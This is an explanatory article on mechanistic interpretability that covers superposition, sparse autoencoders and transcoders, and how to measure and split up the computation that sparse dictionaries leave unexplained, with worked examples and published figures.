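# Unexplained computation in large neural networks and the long tail of mechanisms

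## Features, circuits and what it means to leave computation unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes the procedure a language model uses to finish a sentence. Developers choose the network's structure and an objective, usually predicting the next piece of text, and an automatic training process then adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the predictions are good. Anyone with access to the network can read every parameter and every intermediate result on any input, but these values don't by themselves explain how the network produces its outputs.

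Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. A partial account may be enough to change one behaviour, but predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs requires a nearly complete one. They describe reverse engineering as breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. Every way of breaking up a large network that researchers have tried so far has left some of the computation unexplained, though how much appears to remain depends considerably on what they measure.

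### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these vectors. An activation is the vector that the network computes for one token at one layer.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's layout in a way that most later work has adopted. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes this sum as its input. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's through several attention heads that work in parallel. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers handle each position separately. They multiply the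 vector by a matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. This makes the stream a bottleneck, and Elhage and colleagues expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret.

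### Features and superposition

The obvious units to study, neurons, are poor ones because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Attention heads have the same problem.

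Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input, or of the upcoming output, that the network represents. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. The further the activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it hard to give a satisfactory definition of a feature. Their working definition was that features are the properties that would get their own neurons in a large enough network.

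A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a simple example. Take two features, each independently present with probability $p$, and store both in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive value means the first feature is present and a negative value means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and $h$ is zero, as it is when neither is present. If $p$ is 1%, that happens on one input in 10,000, and a decoder that clips negative values to zero recovers about 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder recovers at most half. Small networks learn this encoding on their own. When Elhage and colleagues trained them on synthetic data in which every feature was always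 present, the networks gave separate directions to the features that counted most in the training loss and dropped the rest. As the researchers made all the features rarer, the networks represented more of them, at first in opposed pairs like the one above.

Superposition causes the least interference when features are rare. A search through the activations is also most likely to miss rare features, because they seldom appear in the sample.

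### Sparse dictionaries

If an activation is the sum of a few directions from a very long list, it may be possible to learn the list. A sparse dictionary is such a learned list, and researchers call its entries latents, to keep them apart from whatever features the network really has. The commonest kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a long vector of latent activations $\mathbf{f}$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

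$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_d$ are the directions, each of length one, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are constant offsets. Training minimises, over a dataset $X$ of activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1$$

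The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total activity of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. Reducing one term tends to increase the other, so whoever trains the dictionary chooses $\lambda$ to set the trade-off. The resulting sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. One latent tracked Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron tracked Arabic script; the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

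What the dictionary misses, $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, is the reconstruction residual, also called dark matter. (It has nothing to do with the residual stream, despite the name.) Its usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation:

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}}\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}}\lVert \mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert_2^2}$$

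Nothing in the training loss, and nothing in this fraction, refers to what later layers do with the activation.

### From features to circuits

An SAE describes a state of the network. Researchers describe a step of computation with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to predict a layer's output from its input. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that a cross-layer transcoder takes the MLP input at one layer and predicts the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

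Researchers can use these parts to look for circuits, which are parts of the network's computational graph that account for a given behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder and drew an attribution graph for one prompt at a time. The graph shows the linear effects that run from the input tokens through the active latents to the output, and its error nodes represent whatever the transcoder failed to capture. A mechanism is a computation that the network reuses across many inputs and that someone could describe on its own. Researchers disagree about how to count mechanisms.

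Shi and colleagues grade claims about these objects by strength on a six-level scale. The claim that some decoder can recover a feature from the activations ranks near the bottom, and it does not show that the network uses the feature. The top level is for accounts that correctly predict the effects of interventions they were not fitted to.

### Three things called unexplained

The reported unexplained share of a network may be the share of variance in the activations that a dictionary failed to reconstruct, or the share of influence on the output that passes through unlabelled parts. It may also be the share of prompts for which researchers looked for an account of what the network did and found none that satisfied them. Shi and colleagues collected published figures of all three kinds and concluded that they are not directly comparable, because they have different denominators and test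 different properties. Another survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), likewise advises keeping reconstruction, recovery of known features and preserved behaviour as separate endpoints.

An invented example shows how much the figures can differ. Suppose a small network approves or refuses payment requests, and its activation at one layer is three numbers. The first tracks the length of the request. It has a variance of 100 and doesn't affect the decision. The second is +1 for a known account and −1 for an unknown one, with half the requests of each kind, so its variance is 1. The third is 0.5 if the request contains a certain odd phrase, which happens in 2 requests out of 100, and zero otherwise. The network adds the second number to 20 times the third and approves the request if the total is above zero. Without the phrase, it approves known accounts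 and refuses unknown ones. The phrase adds 10 to the total, so the network approves any request that contains it.

Now take a dictionary that rebuilds length and account perfectly and always returns zero for the phrase. Its mean squared error is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, against a total variance of about 101, so it leaves 0.005% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained share is much larger when measured by influence on the decision. Over 100 requests, the account contributes 1 point each time, for a total of 100, and the phrase contributes 10 points twice, for a total of 20, so the phrase carries a sixth of the influence, or 17%. An analyst who goes through the requests one by one will be able to explain 98 of them. Of the other two, one will typically come from a known account, which the network would have approved anyway, and a lenient analyst might count that one as explained too. By this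 count, between 1% and 2% of requests are unexplained, but the phrase determines the decision on the two requests where it occurs. Worse, if the lengths of requests were ten times as spread out, the variance figure would drop another hundredfold without any decision changing.

Real networks can behave like this. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) reports that in GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, two of the 768 directions at the final layer carry 90% of the variance. Removing the variation along those two did not worsen the model's predictions. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance, which carry 99% of the total, raised its perplexity from 29.3 to 269. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports a similar result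 in GPT-2's middle layers, where keeping only about 95% of the variance raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

GPT-2 is an extreme case, though. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, variance was spread widely, and choosing directions by variance worked about as well as choosing them by their effect on the output scores. Concentration can also differ within a model family. Quemy saw none at any layer tested in the 70-million-parameter Pythia, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports over 90% of the variance along a single direction at layers 3 to 7 of the 160-million-parameter Pythia. All of these tests concern the directions of highest variance rather than sparse dictionaries, so they show that a variance figure can mislead, but not that it does mislead about any particular dictionary.

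Shi and colleagues describe a more direct case, an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representation of a concept into a small component, built from the directions that most affect which words the model will produce, and the remainder. The small component held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Yet swapping it for the matching component of a second concept put that concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The model is proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

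The mismatch may also be systematic. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation biases* that networks can represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex, highly nonlinear ones. The earlier study *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) traces this partly to the order in which networks learn features and partly to the larger number of ways to represent a nonlinear feature. If this bias holds for language models, a score based on variance gives more weight to simple features than to complex ones.

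### Three ways to count coverage

Coverage is the share of a network's computation that somebody has explained, and it depends on how we count. In the payment network, two computations affect the decision, the account check and the phrase override, and the analyst has found only the account check. Coverage is one half if we count mechanisms. It is 98% if we count by frequency of use, since the account check runs on every request and the override on 2 in 100. It is 99% if we count by effect on behaviour, because a copy of the network without the override would make the same decision on about 99 requests out of 100.

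The two high figures depend on who is sending the requests. A thief who learns the phrase will put it in every request, and coverage by frequency or by effect then falls sharply, although the network and the analysis have not changed. Coverage by number of mechanisms would stay at one half, but counting mechanisms requires an agreed unit. As Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from 512 latents to 4,096 and then 16,384, the number of latents for base64 (a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary characters) went from one to three to many more. One of the three responded to base64 strings that encode readable text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for. It is not obvious whether the three latents are one mechanism or three. The researchers said they were "least able to answer" the question of how much their features explain.

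For many purposes, it is enough to explain a high share of a network's computation, weighted by frequency or effect. Safety claims are harder to support. A single example can show that a network contains a dangerous mechanism, but the claim that it contains none covers the whole network, including parts that run once in a million inputs. Some researchers have hoped to support that claim by listing every feature. Both the size and the contents of the unexplained remainder therefore matter.

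### A few general mechanisms or a long tail

One of two opposed expectations about that is that a capable network runs mostly on a modest number of general mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning that networks generalise to inputs they never saw in training because they share computation across cases. There is evidence for sharing. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison highlights Anthropic's finding that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. If this is typical, an analyst who has described the main mechanisms has described most of the computation, and the remainder should mostly reflect imprecision in the tools.

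The other expectation is that much of the ability lies in a long tail of special mechanisms. Many of these are heuristics that link a narrow input pattern to an output preference, and each solves part of a task for only some inputs. Bricken and colleagues expected a long tail of features even in their one-layer model, so that each further gain in what the dictionary explains would require more and more features. Their larger dictionaries did keep revealing rarer ones. Quemy found that 34% of tokens needed only 8 dimensions of GPT-2's final layer for an adequate prediction, while 39% needed more than 128, and the tokens that needed more dimensions were disproportionately rare ones. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that look arbitrary to researchers.

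This evidence doesn't settle which view is right, partly because the same observation can fit both. The splitting base64 latents could be separate mechanisms that a small dictionary had merged, or one mechanism that a large dictionary has divided. A network might also use general mechanisms for common cases and special ones for everything else. The two views differ most clearly on how much work further explanation will take. If there are a few general mechanisms, new behaviours should get easier to explain as more of those mechanisms become known. If there is a long tail, new behaviours will keep involving new mechanisms, and the last few per cent of coverage may take more work than all the rest.

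## Measuring how much a sparse dictionary fails to reconstruct

Researchers have to measure the unexplained remainder before they can tell whether it is tool error or a long tail. Most published figures come from sparse dictionaries, because their reconstruction residual is easy to compute, but its apparent size depends heavily on the measure. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a dictionary of 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. Inserting the dictionary preserved 98.2% of the model's performance by one common measure, but by another it made GPT-4 only about as good as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

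### Fraction of variance unexplained

FVU takes less compute than the other measures because it needs only the activations and their reconstructions. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the dictionary does no better than always returning the average activation. Many papers instead report $1-\mathrm{FVU}$, called the variance explained.

Papers don't all compute it in the same way. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses

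$$\text{explained variance} = 1-\frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j)}$$

where $j$ runs over the dimensions of the activation. The variance of an error is its mean square minus the square of its mean, so a constant error costs nothing here. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, and every reconstruction is off by the same vector, of squared length 20. The usual FVU is 0.20, while this formula gives a perfect score.

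Rescaling the activations also changes the measured error. Gao and colleagues centred each activation and scaled it to length one before computing the error, which gives every token equal weight. Without rescaling, tokens with very long activations get much more weight.

FVU also means little without the dictionary's size and sparsity. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having an entry for every possible direction. Such a dictionary would explain nothing. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions.

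High explained variance doesn't show that the dictionary found the right directions, either. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on synthetic data, where the true directions were known. Two kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match among the latents. A third kind, trained on the same sort of data, recovered 99.9% of the true directions.

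For this subject, the most important thing that reconstruction error fails to measure is the effect on the model's behaviour. In GPT-2 small, the activation at the first token of a text is more than ten times as long as those at other positions in most layers. Gao and colleagues found it unusually easy to reconstruct, even after rescaling, but replacing it with its reconstruction damaged the model's predictions more than doing so at other positions. Attention from later tokens goes to this first position when there is nothing relevant to look up, and small errors in its activation apparently do a lot of harm to the predictions.

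### Loss after splicing

The obvious remedy is to test the reconstruction inside the model. Researchers run the model on some text, replace the activation at one layer with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, let the later layers carry on from there, and measure the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and its unit is the nat. The cost of the splice is

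$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}=\mathrm{CE}(\hat{\mathbf{x}})-\mathrm{CE}(\mathbf{x})$$

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures fidelity primarily by this difference and secondarily by variance explained.

A cost of 0.1 nats is hard to judge on its own, so many papers turn it into a percentage called loss recovered. They compare the splice with an ablation, in which they delete the activation altogether:

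$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{ablated}}-\mathrm{CE}(\hat{\mathbf{x}})}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{ablated}}-\mathrm{CE}(\mathbf{x})}$$

This percentage depends on what replaces the deleted activation. Zero ablation uses zeros, while mean ablation uses the average activation and so removes only what varies from token to token. Mean ablation is the natural counterpart of FVU, which uses the same baseline. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model far more, so nearly any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

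A hypothetical model has a loss of 2 nats. Splicing in a dictionary raises the loss to 2.18, mean ablation raises it to 7, and zero ablation raises it to 12. The dictionary therefore recovers 98.2% of the loss against the zero baseline and 96.4% against the mean baseline. Switching from the zero baseline to the mean baseline doubles the same dictionary's unrecovered share, from 1.8% to 3.6%. Researchers use both baselines, and Shi and colleagues warn that the resulting scores are not comparable.

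Even the plain difference in nats misses some failures. It is an average over tokens, so it may barely change when a dictionary loses a rare computation. It also depends only on the probability of the true next token, so it doesn't change if the splice merely redistributes probability among the other tokens. For this reason many researchers also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens before and after the splice.

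A dictionary can preserve a model's behaviour even when no one understands its latents. Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by using an automatic method to describe each latent with short token patterns that include wildcards. They then ran the model on the activations that these descriptions predicted, instead of the real latent activations. In the best case, the result beat a baseline that predicts each token from the one before it, but most of what the dictionary had reconstructed was still missing. The descriptions were crude, so better ones would close some of this gap.

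### Loss converted into training compute

Gao and colleagues preferred to ask how good a model the spliced network amounts to. If $L(C)$ is the loss of an ordinary model of the same family trained with compute $C$, they look for the compute $C_{\text{eq}}$ at which

$$L(C_{\text{eq}})=\mathrm{CE}(\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

and report $C_{\text{eq}}$ as a share of the compute that trained the real model. For the 16-million-latent dictionary in GPT-4, this share was 10%.

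98.2% and 10% can describe the same dictionary because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. A small increase in loss can therefore correspond to losing most of the training compute. Suppose that loss in the invented model's family is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute. Going from 2 to 2.18 nats raises loss by 9%, and a model with 9% more loss needs only $1.09^{-20}$, or about 18%, of the compute.

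This is probably the least misleading of the three numbers, but calculating it requires a series of models trained with different amounts of compute, which outsiders rarely have. It also misses anything that the underlying loss misses. Models with equal loss can still differ in ability. The spliced GPT-4 may make quite different mistakes from a smaller model with the same average loss, so the 10% can't be read as the share of GPT-4's abilities that survived.

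### What the large dictionaries of 2024 left over

The best-known figure for variance explained in a production model comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. All three explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which therefore had roughly 12 million working latents.

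Would a bigger dictionary get rid of the rest? Gao and colleagues, whose work first appeared in the same year, found that error falls with compute as a power law, but towards a floor above zero. Their fit for GPT-4, with $C$ as a fraction of GPT-4's own training compute, was

$$\text{normalised error}=0.09+0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

The formula gives an error of 0.24 at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute and 0.15 at the full amount, which is a very large extrapolation. The formula's constant term accounts for 0.09 of that 0.15.

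A second fit, to dictionaries trained until they stop improving, models error as a function of both the number of latents $n$ and the number active at once, $k$. Its constant term, the error floor, depends on $k$ and is about 0.20 for 32 active latents and 0.18 for 128. For 16 million latents with 32 active, the fit predicts another 0.10 of error above the floor, and doubling the number of latents would remove only about 11% of that 0.10. The two fits give quite different values for the floor, so the evidence that a floor exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

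The constant surprised the researchers, since an arbitrarily large dictionary can in principle reconstruct anything. They guessed that activations contain some parts with little structure, or in the extreme case pure noise. As a control, they trained dictionaries on random Gaussian data with 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small. The error fell as $n^{-0.04}$ on this noise, compared with roughly $n^{-0.26}$ on real GPT-2 activations. Ten times as many latents would cut the error by 45% on the real activations but by only 9% on noise. The error from a noisy component would therefore fall so slowly that it would look constant over any practical range of dictionary sizes. The control shows that noise could produce the constant, but not that GPT-4's activations contain noise. Other structure that sparse dictionaries fit poorly might have the same effect.

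In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found the floor again in a different model family. They fitted a power law plus a constant to the reconstruction error of Google's public Gemma Scope dictionaries for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They also split the residual into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't. The second part hardly shrank as dictionaries with similar sparsity grew wider. Other kinds of dictionary may not have this floor, but making this kind bigger does not seem to remove it.

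Gao and colleagues found that, with $k$ fixed, larger language models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and that the error fell more slowly as latents were added.

### When one direction dominates the score

The GPT-2 and Pythia results showed that some models have most of their activation variance along one or two directions. One cause is massive activations, extremely large values that appear in a few dimensions at a few token positions. A dictionary that reconstructs the dominant direction accurately will score very well even if it reconstructs the other directions poorly.

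*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* derives the size of the effect. Let $w_1$ be the share of variance along the dominant direction, and call everything else the content variance. The error along the dominant direction and the error outside it are at right angles, so their squares add up, and the total FVU is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}=w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{dominant}}+(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

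Dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero. Dropping it leaves

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}\approx\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

In the middle layer of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction holds 99.888% of the variance ($w_1$), leaving 0.112% elsewhere. The dictionary explains 99.96% of the total variance, but almost all of the 0.037% it misses lies outside the dominant direction, where it amounts to about 33% of the variance. The correction factor that converts 0.037% to 33% is $1/(1-0.99888)$, or about 890.

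The same study trained comparable dictionaries, with 64 active latents, on other models:

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Total FVU | Content FVU | Rise in loss after splicing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.33 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.008 | 0.26 | 0.089 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.013 | 0.28 | 0.238 |
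| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.047 | 0.21 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.22 | 0.080 |

The Qwen dictionary's total FVU is about 1/180 of the Gemma-2-9B dictionary's, but its content FVU is higher, and splicing it in degrades the model more. Content FVU doesn't replace the splice test, because Pythia-6.9B has a lower content FVU than Qwen but degrades twice as much. These dictionaries were small, with four latents per dimension, so Qwen's content FVU of 33% is not the lowest achievable.

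Part of the error was avoidable. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, Qwen's content FVU dropped from 0.33 to 0.22 and the performance lost to the splice fell by 44%. The standard dictionary had used nearly all its active latents on the dominant direction whenever a massive activation occurred. In GPT-2, the same change lowered content FVU by only about 2%.

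This undermines some published figures much more than others. For Gemma Scope 2, a later set of public dictionaries from Google, the median content FVU was about twice the total. For the Qwen Scope dictionaries, it was 99 times the total on unfiltered text, but dropping the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths reduced the ratio to about 1.03 at the layers tested. The ratio for OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries is also 1.03 when the error is computed on rescaled activations, as Gao and colleagues computed it. On raw activations, the ratio for the same dictionary is 10.9. Gao and colleagues rescaled GPT-4's activations in the same way, so a dominant direction is unlikely to explain their constant term.

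The 65% figure for Claude 3 Sonnet is less protected against inflation by a high-variance direction, because Templeton and colleagues multiplied all activations by one common number, which leaves FVU unchanged. If half of the model's variance lay along one well-reconstructed direction, an overall FVU of 35% would mean that about 70% of the remaining variance was unexplained.

### Are the errors worse than random ones?

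Two dictionaries with the same FVU can do different amounts of damage, even if neither is affected by a dominant direction, because the damage depends on the direction of the errors. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities about two to four and a half times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the errors pathological. If SAE errors are systematically worse than random ones, lowering FVU might not make dictionaries more faithful.

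In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reproduced the result but questioned the comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A uniformly random vector lies mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary, and the model responds weakly to it. A fairer random error should resemble the actual differences between activations.

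Lee and Heimersheim built baseline errors by taking the difference between two activations unrelated to the one being tested and scaling it to the length of the SAE error. The two activations were either real or random with the same mean and covariance as real ones. An earlier baseline, which moved the activation towards another activation, was too harsh because partly erasing the original is unusually damaging. With the new baselines, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, SAE errors and covariance-matched errors changed the predictions by almost the same amount. At other layers the match was looser, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that the model was more sensitive to movement towards activations it had generated itself than to movement in random directions, which supports the case for a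 better baseline.

The reply seems right about the word "pathological", at least for GPT-2 small, the only model in these experiments, but this doesn't make the damage any smaller. SAE errors do about as much damage as swapping in a realistic difference between two activations, which is roughly what one would expect if the residual contains things the model uses. Treating an FVU of 10% as minor noise therefore underestimates what is missing.

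A larger reconstruction error does not always change the model's output more. End-to-end SAEs, which researchers train to preserve the model's output probabilities, generally leave larger squared errors than ordinary SAEs but change the output less. They would therefore score worse on FVU and better on KL divergence.

### What a report of reconstruction quality should contain

No single one of these numbers is safe to quote alone. Someone judging a claim about a dictionary should expect to find:

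- The model and layer, the number of latents, the share of them that are dead, and L0.
- FVU with its formula, computed on raw or rescaled activations as stated, and a note of any tokens left out. Engels and colleagues, for instance, skip the first 200 tokens of each text because early tokens are easier to reconstruct.
- The share of variance along the dominant direction, and the content FVU.
- The loss in nats before and after splicing, on the same text, together with the KL divergence. A percentage of loss recovered needs the ablated loss next to it, and the kind of ablation.
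- The compute-equivalent of the spliced loss, if the developer has the smaller models to work it out.
- The damage from random errors of the same length with the covariance of real activations.
- The spread over several training runs. In one comparison of Qwen dictionaries that differed only in their random seed, content FVU was 0.323 with a standard deviation of 0.008, so a difference of half a percentage point between two single runs would mean very little.

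## Finding out what the reconstruction residual contains

FVU and the splice tests measure how large the residual is, but whether it can be reduced depends on what is in it. A larger dictionary should capture features that the current one has missed, but it may not remove errors that the dictionary itself adds.

Engels and colleagues tell these apart by trying to predict the residual from the activation with a linear function. In the payment network, for example, the dictionary rebuilt length and account perfectly but always returned zero for the phrase. The residual was therefore the third number of the activation, which a linear function can recover exactly. A linear function can also recover any other direction that a dictionary leaves out entirely. If the dictionary instead had a latent for the phrase, but activated it too weakly for long requests and too strongly for short ones, the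 error would depend on a combination of phrase and length, and a linear function would mostly fail to predict it.

### Splitting the residual

Engels and colleagues ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. After dropping the early tokens, they had about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 and scored them on the other 97,000. A large sample matters because the linear map has a coefficient for every pair of dimensions, and these models have thousands. The 329 dictionaries came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar public collection for Llama.

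Write $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for the residual. The first step is to find the matrix that best predicts it (the regression also has a constant term, left out here):

$$B^*=\arg\min_B\sum_{\mathbf{x}}\lVert B\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{e}\rVert_2^2$$

The linear part of the residual is $B^*\mathbf{x}$, and the nonlinear part is $\mathbf{e}-B^*\mathbf{x}$. The score, $R^2$, is the share of the residual's variance that $B^*\mathbf{x}$ accounts for. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across dictionaries and was lower for those with more latents or more latents active at once.

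Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, so a linear map could score well just by undoing this shrinkage. If that were all it did, its predictions would point almost exactly along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5, so shrinkage alone does not explain the score.

The next step is to ask how much of the activation stays unexplained even with the linear prediction added to the reconstruction:

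$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}=1-R^2\big(\mathbf{x},\ \hat{\mathbf{x}}+B^*\mathbf{x}\big)\approx(1-R^2_{\text{residual}})\times\mathrm{FVU}$$

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, this number hardly changed with the number of latents when L0 stayed about the same, but it fell when more latents were active. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues checked, it also fell somewhat as the number of latents grew, though few dictionaries were available there.

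A separate regression predicts only the squared length of the residual, $\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert_2^2$, from the activation. Its $R^2$ was mostly between 0.70 and 0.95, and lower in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the number of active latents, did worse except in the earliest layers. Different dictionaries also reconstructed largely the same tokens badly, since multiplying a small dictionary's error on each token by a constant predicted a larger dictionary's error well. How hard a token is to reconstruct therefore seems to depend more on its activation than on the particular training run.

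### Testing the two parts

A regression will split anything into two parts, so Engels and colleagues tested whether these two differ in kind.

One test uses the squared length again. Suppose a vector $\mathbf{v}$ is a sum of features $w_i\mathbf{y}_i$, whose directions $\mathbf{y}_i$ have length one and are at right angles, and each strength $w_i$ is either zero or a fixed value $s_i$. Then $w_i^2=s_iw_i$, and so

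$$\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_2^2=\sum_i w_i^2=\sum_i s_iw_i=\Big(\sum_i s_i\mathbf{y}_i\Big)\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

The squared length of such a vector is exactly a linear function of the vector. This holds only roughly when the directions overlap and the strengths vary, but a sum of sparse features should still score well. The activations themselves scored almost perfectly, the linear part of the residual scored well, and the nonlinear part scored notably lower. Some of this gap follows from how the linear part is defined, because a linear map of a sum of features is also a sum of features. The test is therefore better evidence about the nonlinear part than about the linear one.

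Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the residual from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 16,000 latents, for which the two parts are similar in size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the linear part. When a language model described the new latents and then used the descriptions to predict where they would be active, it did about 5 percentage points worse on those from the nonlinear part. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. The SAE still explained about 41% of the variance in the nonlinear part, which is a lot for something supposed to contain few features.

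In the splice test, adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more than its share. Leaving out the nonlinear part therefore hurts performance too.

### The fitted curve and its floor

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active per token, Engels and colleagues fitted

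$$\mathrm{FVU}=0.186+2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

where $W$ is the number of latents. They also estimated a constant $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ of 0.122. For 16,384 latents, $W^{-0.317}$ is 0.046, so the second term is 0.125 and the FVU is 0.31. For 1,048,576 latents the second term is 0.033 and the FVU is 0.22. Making the dictionary 64 times as large thus removes 0.09. Another factor of 64 would remove only 0.024 more.

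| Latents | Total FVU | Falls with width | Linear, does not fall | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 67,108,864 (extrapolated) | 0.195 | 0.009 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

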